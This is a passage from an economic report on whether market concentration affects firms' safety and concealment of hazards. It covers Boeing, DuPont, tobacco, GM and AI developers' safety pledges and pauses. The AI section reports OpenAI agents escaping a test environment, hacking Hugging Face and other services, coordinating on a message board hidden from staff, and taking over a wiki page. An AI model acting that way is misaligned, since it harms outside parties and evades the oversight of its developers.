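Delegation was not sufficient to cause a disaster either, since European regulators also let approved manufacturers, including Airbus, check much of their own work. At Boeing, delegation made the commercial pressure more dangerous because employees who knew about a hazard could keep that knowledge inside the company. Delegation could have had the same effect at a monopolist trying to cut costs.

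### The door plug and the production limit

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. During a repair at Boeing's factory, workers had removed the four bolts that hold the plug in place and had not put them back. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, as AVweb's *Boeing to Boost Monthly 737 Production Further in 2026* reports, and said that the FAA's inspections had been ineffective.

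This fault was unrelated to MCAS or to the rush to match the A320neo in 2011, so it is some evidence of a wider problem at Boeing, although the factory was also under pressure to deliver aircraft.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing produced far fewer than that in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so the limit was not always what held back production. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026, after further inspections, the FAA supported an increase to 47, according to AviationPros. AirInsight's *737 MAX* dates the end of the fixed limit to March 2026 and reports that the FAA had begun returning more responsibility for approving individual aircraft to Boeing's representatives.

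A limit on production penalises Boeing even when its customers cannot switch manufacturers, but it also makes airlines wait longer for aircraft. A regulator may hesitate to keep such a limit for long when there are only two manufacturers. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in May 2026 that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful," according to the Miami Herald.

The FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737-10, in October 2026. Boeing (2026) announced that the plane has an improved system for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. Airlines have ordered 1,555 of the planes, according to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing had prepared another 737 assembly line, but that the FAA still had to audit it before deliveries could begin.

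### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The fine was about as large as the discount Boeing might have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training.

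According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety measures. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant.

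Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to protect passengers, according to FlightGlobal, but wrote that he had no authority to block it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*) and refused to rehear the case in May.

Boeing was therefore never convicted over the crashes. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot. In August 2026 Boeing admitted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The same month, a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems that led to the door plug failure (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's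 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

The 737 MAX shows that pressure to hurry and weak punishment for an unsafe product can exist in the same duopoly, although a single case cannot show whether duopolies are more dangerous than other markets. In 2011 Boeing risked losing hundreds of orders to Airbus if it updated the 737 too late, yet in 2019 most airlines could not leave Boeing after learning that the updated plane was unsafe. A third manufacturer with spare capacity would have given those airlines an alternative, but it would also have competed for American Airlines' order. A merger with Airbus would have removed the pressure to match the A320neo and left airlines with no other supplier.

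## Dominant firms that concealed hazards

Boeing kept a hazard from its regulator while it was competing with Airbus for orders, so strong competition does not stop firms from concealing dangers. Market power, the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing many customers, might still make concealment more likely. Or it might only make concealment more damaging, because more people use a dominant firm's product and fewer can switch.

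### What a firm gains and risks by hiding a hazard

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use much the same condition as the one for breaking a safety law. Continuing a harmful practice pays if

B > π × (L + R),

where B is the gain from continuing, π the chance of discovery, L the legal cost and R the lost future business.

Market power can affect every term. High margins raise B. π is lower when a firm funds most of the research on its own product, because few outsiders can discover the hazard, and when it has fewer rivals, because fewer experts would gain by exposing it. Lobbying can reduce L by weakening the law, and R is lower when customers have no alternative.

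But a dominant firm also has more future profit to lose, attracts more attention from regulators and journalists, and is worth suing because it can pay large damages. Size alone may not matter much, because doubling a firm's sales roughly doubles both its gain from hiding a hazard and the damages it would owe. The exception is a judgment-proof firm, whose L cannot exceed its assets.

### DuPont and C8

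From 1951 DuPont used the chemical C8, also known as PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in the environment, and it accumulates in human blood. By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that C8 had caused defects in rat fetuses. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had birth defects of the eyes or nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

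In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it. That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide what to do. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using C8. They could also have built an incinerator for $1 million and run it for $1 million a year. They chose to keep using C8 without the incinerator, and the company more than doubled its production.

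Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth in 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | at least $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal payments that DuPont eventually made | about $100 million |

The incinerator was clearly worth building for society, but it was worth it for shareholders only if the chance of having to make those payments was above about 19 per cent ($18.8 million divided by $100 million).

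The legal payments look small because they came late. DuPont's largest settlement was $670 million in 2017. At the 9.8 per cent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, it was worth about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had expected to make all its legal payments in 1994, they would have been worth about $450 million, and a 4 per cent chance of detection would have justified the incinerator.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives put the chance of being caught as high as 19 per cent, because DuPont was caught only through a series of unlikely events. The farmers who first sued happened to find a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxin, but not yet ill, claim the cost of medical monitoring. If four such events each had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 per cent of the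 time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the victims might have discovered the pollution another way.

The 19 per cent figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the figure. On the other hand, the figure assumes that an incinerator would have prevented all the later payments, although DuPont had already been releasing C8 for 33 years. The calculation shows that polluting could have been the profitable choice, but not that the executives reasoned this way. Their memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was harmless, though it omitted important findings.

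DuPont owned the Teflon brand but had no monopoly on the material. Its original patent had expired, and companies such as ICI and Hoechst made the same polymer. Its rivals did not expose the hazard, since they used C8 too and doing so would have drawn attention to their own pollution.

DuPont's control of information mattered more than its share of sales. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company had helped shape the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which presumed that substances already in use were safe and relied on manufacturers to report evidence that they were not. It was also a major local employer of chemists, so state regulators had reason not to antagonise it. A smaller company would have had less influence, even in a market with just as few sellers.

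### The cigarette companies' joint strategy

In the early 1950s, six companies sold nearly all American cigarettes. In 1953, after research linking smoking to cancer alarmed the public, the heads of five of them met. According to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, they agreed that no company would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. By January 1954, these companies had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. That month they published a newspaper advertisement saying they believed their products did not injure health and promising to fund objective research.

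Without such an agreement, a company might have gained by warning smokers about its rivals. Suppose a company with 30 per cent of the market advertises a safer cigarette. The advertisement wins it another 5 per cent of the market but also frightens a tenth of all smokers into quitting. The company's sales rise from 30 to 31.5 per cent of the original market, while its rivals' fall from 70 to 58.5 per cent. If every company ran such advertisements, they would all lose sales.

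Some competition over health continued after the agreement. Companies promoted filters and "light" cigarettes as less harmful, although they knew for decades that neither meaningfully reduced the risk. Competition therefore led companies to falsely reassure smokers, even though it could also have led them to warn smokers.

The companies also controlled much of the research. They jointly funded scientists and cited the results as independent. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006 and wrote that lawyers had told scientists what to research and what to avoid, according to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of fraud in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). But an earlier ruling had prevented Kessler from taking away the companies' past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty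 of Conspiracy* described her sanctions as minor.

In 1997 Liggett, which had only about 2 per cent of the market, became the first tobacco company to acknowledge that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also gave internal documents to the states that were suing the industry. Kessler later exempted it from her remedies, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Liggett had less profit to protect than its larger rivals and could not easily have afforded to lose the lawsuits. A merger that absorbed Liggett would have removed the first company willing to make these admissions.

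In this case, concentration probably did help the companies hide the hazard, by making their agreement easier to reach. The danger itself was public by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, but the companies concealed how much they knew and created enough doubt to keep people smoking.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned too easily, although he knew it did not meet the company's specification. A bump or a heavy key ring could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew by 2004 that the new Chevrolet Cobalt could stall this way. In 2005 the company rejected a better switch that would have added about a dollar to the cost of each car.

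Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that engineers had treated stalling as an inconvenience because they did not realise it disabled the airbags. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, which made the fault much harder for investigators to trace. An expert working for a dead driver's family discovered the change in 2013. Prosecutors later said GM had known by the spring of 2012 that the fault could disable the airbags. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days, but it did not begin a recall until February 2014. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

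GM was the largest carmaker in the United States, but it was under heavy competitive pressure. Its market share fell from about 26 per cent in 2005 to 18 per cent in 2013, it lost more than $10 billion in 2005, and it went bankrupt in 2009. The decision to save a dollar on a small, cheap car fits that pressure better than it fits an effort to protect monopoly profits.

GM's size may still have contributed to the delay, because different departments each knew only some of the facts. The federal safety agency missed the connection as well. A Wisconsin police officer linked the switch to an airbag failure in a 2007 report, and the agency twice decided not to open an investigation.

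GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case in 2015. Its American sales had risen by about 5 per cent in the year of the recall, even though buyers could choose among many other carmakers.

### Firms with strong rivals, and very small ones

Merck's handling of its painkiller Vioxx shows that a strong rival does not prevent concealment. Merck had a patent on Vioxx but competed hard with Celebrex, a similar painkiller. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug. Merck suggested that the difference arose because the older drug protected the heart. The journal's editors later said that the article had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

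The Japanese company Takata had about a fifth of the world market for airbags, well behind the leader, Autoliv. From about 2000 it gave carmakers false test data on airbags that could explode and spray metal fragments. Takata had won business with a cheaper propellant, which former Autoliv scientists say they examined in the late 1990s and refused to copy because it was too dangerous. Carmakers still kept buying Takata's airbags for more than a decade.

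Small firms in competitive markets have also concealed hazards. Peanut Corporation of America processed about 2.5 per cent of the country's peanuts. It shipped products that had tested positive for salmonella, and it falsified certificates to say they were safe. An outbreak in 2008 and 2009 made 714 people ill, and nine died. The company went bankrupt within weeks, and its former head received a 28-year prison sentence. Nestlé had inspected the company's plants and rejected it as a supplier in 2002 and 2006, but other buyers relied on an auditor that the company paid.

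The New England Compounding Center was one of thousands of American pharmacies that mix their own medicines. It shipped injections before getting sterility test results and ignored mould in its clean rooms. In 2012 its contaminated injections gave more than 750 people fungal meningitis or other infections, and at least 64 died.

Both firms were judgment-proof. A firm's market share is also a poor guide to how far the harm can spread. Peanut Corporation had a share of only 2.5 per cent, but its products were ingredients in other companies' food, so more than 3,900 products were recalled. Investigators traced both outbreaks within months, whereas C8 went unnoticed for decades, mainly because infections appear much sooner than cancers and are easier to trace to a product.

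### Counting the firms that did not conceal anything

A list of scandals cannot show how often firms hide hazards, because it leaves out firms that were honest and firms that nobody caught. Suppose that 100 dominant firms and 900 small ones each have a 10 per cent chance of hiding a hazard, and that 10 dominant firms and 90 small ones do so. If journalists and courts expose half of those dominant firms but only one in 20 of the small ones, the public will hear of about five scandals of each kind. Dominant firms will then seem ten times as likely to conceal hazards, although the true rates are the same. If dominant firms are instead exposed less often because they are better at hiding evidence, they will seem less likely than small firms to conceal hazards.

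A very large number of cases can go undetected. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce penalties for chemical companies that submitted overdue reports about the risks of their products. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Shapira and Zingales cite this as evidence that failure to report was rampant when DuPont made its decision in 1984.

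Systematic studies include firms with no recorded violations. *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, by Chen, Su and colleagues, examined 8,427 listed American companies between 2000 and 2018. About 1,300 of them committed a total of 39,325 violations that led to penalties. The researchers measured competition by comparing each company's description of its products in its annual report with changes in its rivals' descriptions of theirs. A high score means that rivals' products are becoming more like the company's.

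Of the third of companies facing the least competition, 17 per cent had a violation in a given year, compared with 7.4 per cent of the third facing the most. After the researchers controlled for size, profitability, industry and other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in competition was associated with penalties about 30 per cent lower. They got similar results when they measured competition with the HHI.

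Chen and colleagues also studied 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. Over the next three years, penalties at the exposed companies fell by about 18 per cent relative to those at companies that had not faced a large cut. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of roughly a third. Misconduct in the two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts. The researchers do not claim that the tariff cuts were fully independent of other influences on misconduct, and they describe their results as associations rather than proof that competition reduces misconduct.

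The study counts only violations that an agency detected and penalised. DuPont's decision in 1984 would not have appeared in such data for many years. If rivals help to expose misconduct, competitive markets should have more recorded violations for the same behaviour, so the true benefit of competition may be larger than the estimate. But the true benefit may be smaller if agencies watch dominant firms more closely.

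The study also covers mostly routine violations, of which about 40 per cent concern workplace safety and another 22 per cent railway safety. It caps the most extreme values so that a few huge cases don't drive the result. The average yearly penalty per company in the analysis is $0.16 million, whereas the total penalties listed come to about $1.1 million per company per year. A pattern found mostly in routine violations, such as missing guard rails, may not hold for concealed hazards that could cause a catastrophe.

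Other researchers have found that competition encourages misconduct. Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu reported in 2009 that Chinese industrial firms facing more competition hid more of their profits from the tax authorities. Jason Snyder studied American liver transplant centres, which could once move patients up the waiting list by putting them in intensive care. When a 2002 reform removed this advantage, intensive care use fell most in areas with several competing centres, which suggests that these centres had been exaggerating how ill their patients were.

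These cases resemble New York's emissions tests, where cheating helped customers but harmed other people. Chen and colleagues propose that competition deters misconduct because customers, workers and investors who disapprove can more easily leave. In their data, sales growth was lower after violations of all kinds, especially in competitive markets. Share prices also fell more in those markets after violations that harmed customers or workers, but showed no clear reaction to environmental violations at any level of competition. Companies facing more competition still committed fewer environmental violations, so competition may offer outsiders some protection even when investors do not punish the harm.

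## What AI developers have done under competition

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, noted a lack of direct studies of how competition affects safety investment in the AI market. That gap largely remains. In its passage on competition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why developers may invest too little in preventing harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace, but it argues from incentives, not spending figures. Tsoy's October 2026 paper is a mathematical model. The evidence from AI itself is therefore mostly a short record of what a few companies have promised, released and disclosed.

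### Safety budgets and staff

Outsiders cannot compare how much developers spend on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies replied to the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people on a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but not their size.

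Staff numbers are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored inference (running the trained models). This is not 20 per cent of all the computing power OpenAI uses. If monitored inference took 40 of every 100 units, monitoring would need another 8.

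OpenAI's non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but that sum does not measure the company's spending on making its own models safe.

### The market at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

How concentrated the market is depends on which companies count as competitors. Three equal leaders would give an HHI of 3,333, above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. If the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Index had equal shares, the HHI would be 1,111. Nine is a generous count of frontier developers, because one of them, DeepSeek, did not have a model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies in April 2026.

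Open-weight models that earn little revenue can still influence the leaders' safety decisions. A cheap alternative holds down the leaders' margins, and in Klein and Leffler's theory a company with lower margins has less to lose from carelessness. A leader's refusal to help with a dangerous task also achieves less if an open-weight model will soon be able to help. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

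### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, now depend explicitly on what competitors do. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

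That last condition may not demand much. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 21 per cent and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends precautions for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. On 2 December, Anthropic's website still listed the July version quoted here as current.

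Its remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk | match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
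| A competitor is close behind and careless | no specific commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The commitment in the first row resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. A merger would bring this commitment into force only if it left Anthropic clearly ahead, so a merger that produced a close duopoly would not. The commitment in the second row is more likely to apply when there are fewer developers, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor and a single careless one cancels the commitment.

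Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. But a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the danger is years away and hard to keep when a valuable model is nearly ready, so a monopolist might have dropped it too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that admitting constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse. The Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

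### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That spring Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, saying the release was experimental. Both cases fit the idea that competition makes developers hurry, but faster tests are not necessarily worse, and a company without rivals would also want to earn money sooner.

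The Future of Life Institute's survey found more recent gaps. OpenAI said outside testers finished testing its latest model only after many OpenAI teams were using it. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention the changes in the model's summary report. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

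Four of the nine developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published a safety framework. Pressure to catch up could explain this, but so could weaker models, which give a developer less to test, or different legal requirements in China.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks for them, some for under $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. The US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security.

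Anthropic probably found it easier to wait because customers could not get the same abilities elsewhere. This supports the argument that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. The restricted release also helped Anthropic commercially. It advertised the model's power, limited Anthropic's liability and gave access to large organisations that might later become paying customers.

OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time after an accident in July 2026. Its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest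 models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

A pause was clearly possible despite competition. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all training runs in which models used tools. The victims of the hack were other companies, which had no say in how OpenAI trained its models. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

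OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers, and OpenAI kept working on its products during the pause. It was also developing Astra, a model that might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance, and OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards during the development of such a model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training, which would make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already pays for.

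On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told investors earlier that month that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met when AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would otherwise have in two. Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold by itself.

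Anthropic has paused model releases without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which goes further than its policy requires when it is in a close race, as it is now. It is too early to tell how much this will cost. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only about three weeks earlier, so it gave up few sales at first. The pause may also make its calls for regulation more persuasive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

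### Evaluators and buyers

In October 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This is the best recent example of developers matching each other's precautions, although OpenAI might have invited evaluators anyway after the Hugging Face hack.

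Favorable reports from outsiders could also reassure business customers and investors. But because developers decide whom to admit, there is a risk that they will choose the most lenient outsiders, as with New York's emissions inspectors.

Some buyers, such as the businesses in Tsoy's model, want safety because they lose money when an AI system makes mistakes, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a contract. xAI offers military AI "without ideological constraints", so a large buyer that dislikes one company's limits can look for a company without them.

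### Do the leaders score higher?

The Index grades companies from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Its July 2026 scores average 2.3 for the three companies with the strongest models and 0.75 for the other six.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | yes |
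| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no |

If the ranking were random, the three capability leaders would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. However, the five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places, which had a 1 in 126 chance of happening randomly. Answering counts towards the score, and the answers give reviewers more evidence to credit. The Index may therefore partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot always distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

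With only nine companies, all in the same world market, even a perfect measure of safety could not show how competition affects it. The leaders also differ from the followers in wealth, age and nationality. Among the five American-owned companies, the three leaders would take the top three places for safety by chance one time in ten. Causation could also run the other way, if a reputation for safety attracts the researchers and customers that put a company in the lead.

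Changes in grades over time don't settle the question either. Since the winter 2025 edition, four companies' grades have fallen, one has risen and three have stayed the same. Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, although both were trying to catch up with the same leaders. The new edition also added two measures, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some scores.

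### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they could support slowing or pausing development. According to the Index, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

Such a deal is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to postpone better models looks much like the delay that the Justice Department accused carmakers of arranging in 1969. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that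 competition itself was harmful.

Developers can still lawfully pause individually, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and share safety research. A common minimum standard is easier to defend than a limit on how fast companies may advance, because each company remains free to exceed it. Anthropic's published conditions may achieve some of what an agreement would, since competitors can read how Anthropic will respond if they take more care.

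A merger would not avoid the antitrust problem. If two of three equal leaders combined, the HHI would rise from 3,333 to 5,556. That increase is more than twenty times the one at which American authorities presume harm in such a market. Competitors can legally ask Congress together for a law that slows all of them down, and they could comply with it without a private agreement. Such a law would constrain Chinese developers less, and their open-weight models are already on computers around the world.

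## Whether the findings carry over to catastrophic harm from AI

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help. Predicting how concentration would affect that risk therefore requires reasoning from other industries, and each finding carries over only if the conditions it depends on also hold for AI.

| Condition | Catastrophic harm from AI | Closest industry studied |
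|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see safety? | hardly | generic drugs |
| Who bears the harm? | mostly outsiders | reactors and banks |
| Can the firm pay for it? | only a small part | reactors |
| Does experience come from small accidents? | for some hazards | reactors |
| Is there a prize for being first? | possibly a very large one | patented medicines, though not closely |
| Can a regulator or insurer check? | only with the developer's help | large aircraft |

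### Where AI resembles other industries

Customers soon notice if a chatbot invents facts, but they cannot tell how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. Hospitals that buy generic drugs also struggle to tell which drug is safer, but they would prefer the safer one if they could identify it. An AI customer might not pay more to protect strangers, so published safety ratings would probably do less to prevent catastrophes than they did to improve cars.

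Banking and nuclear power are the best comparisons for harm to outsiders, but neither is a winner-take-all industry. A bank that lends cautiously, or a reactor that closes for repairs, loses some income but stays in business. Their results also differ, since easier entry made banks riskier but market prices did not make reactors malfunction more often. Research on pollution, which also harms outsiders, is no clearer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin in which more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and a 2016 study by Simon and Prince that contradicts it.

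Reactors also resemble AI in having many small malfunctions and very few disasters. Developers can learn from small accidents about hazards that grow gradually, such as weak security around a test environment, but they would learn much less about a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control. Experience goes out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power, because a reactor runs for decades while developers replace their models within months.

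A patent gives the first company to invent a drug a temporary monopoly on it, but a competitor can still sell a different drug for the same illness, as happened with Vioxx and Celebrex. The prize for being first in AI may be no larger, since no developer's lead has lasted long so far. That could change if using AI to automate AI research lets the leader widen its lead.

Regulators of large aircraft rely on the manufacturer's employees because they know the design best. AI expertise is similarly concentrated inside the developers. But the FAA could check the 737 MAX against established rules, such as how quickly a pilot should respond to a malfunction, whereas there is no agreed test of whether a highly capable AI model would stay under control.

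### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why liability fails to deter a firm that could do more damage than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Very large companies can be in the same position. A firm worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion of harm can lose at most its whole value, so it counts at most a tenth of the harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society but only $10 billion to the firm. If two such firms merge, the same accident would wipe out both businesses, so the merged firm counts a fifth of the harm and values the precaution at $20 billion. It would buy the precaution for $15 billion, which neither firm would have done alone, but it would still refuse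 to pay $50 billion, even though the precaution is worth $100 billion to society.

Liability can make the firm count at most a tenth of the harm. It may count less, because victims would have to prove which company caused the harm, and the owners might already have taken money out as dividends. The firm's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because it includes future profits that the firm would lose by closing. But a worldwide catastrophe would hurt the firm's owners and staff too, which gives them some reason to be careful apart from liability.

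The merger could even make matters worse if the government would rescue the larger company. If a rescue preserved more than half of the merged firm's $2 trillion value, the firm would lose less than $1 trillion and so take less of the harm into account than each firm did before.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule. Suppose adequate care costs $15 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent. If the $1 trillion firm must pay after any catastrophe, care saves it an expected $10 billion, which is less than care costs. If the firm must pay only when it was careless, taking care removes its entire expected loss of $20 billion, so the expense is worthwhile. A negligence rule works only if a court can determine what adequate care is, which is difficult for a new technology.

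### The cap on reactor liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American reactor owners to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and Congress has extended it to 2065. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

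The liability of American nuclear reactor owners is limited to about $16.3 billion per accident, including a possible 5 per cent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress decides whether to compensate victims for damage above that limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half of that damage.

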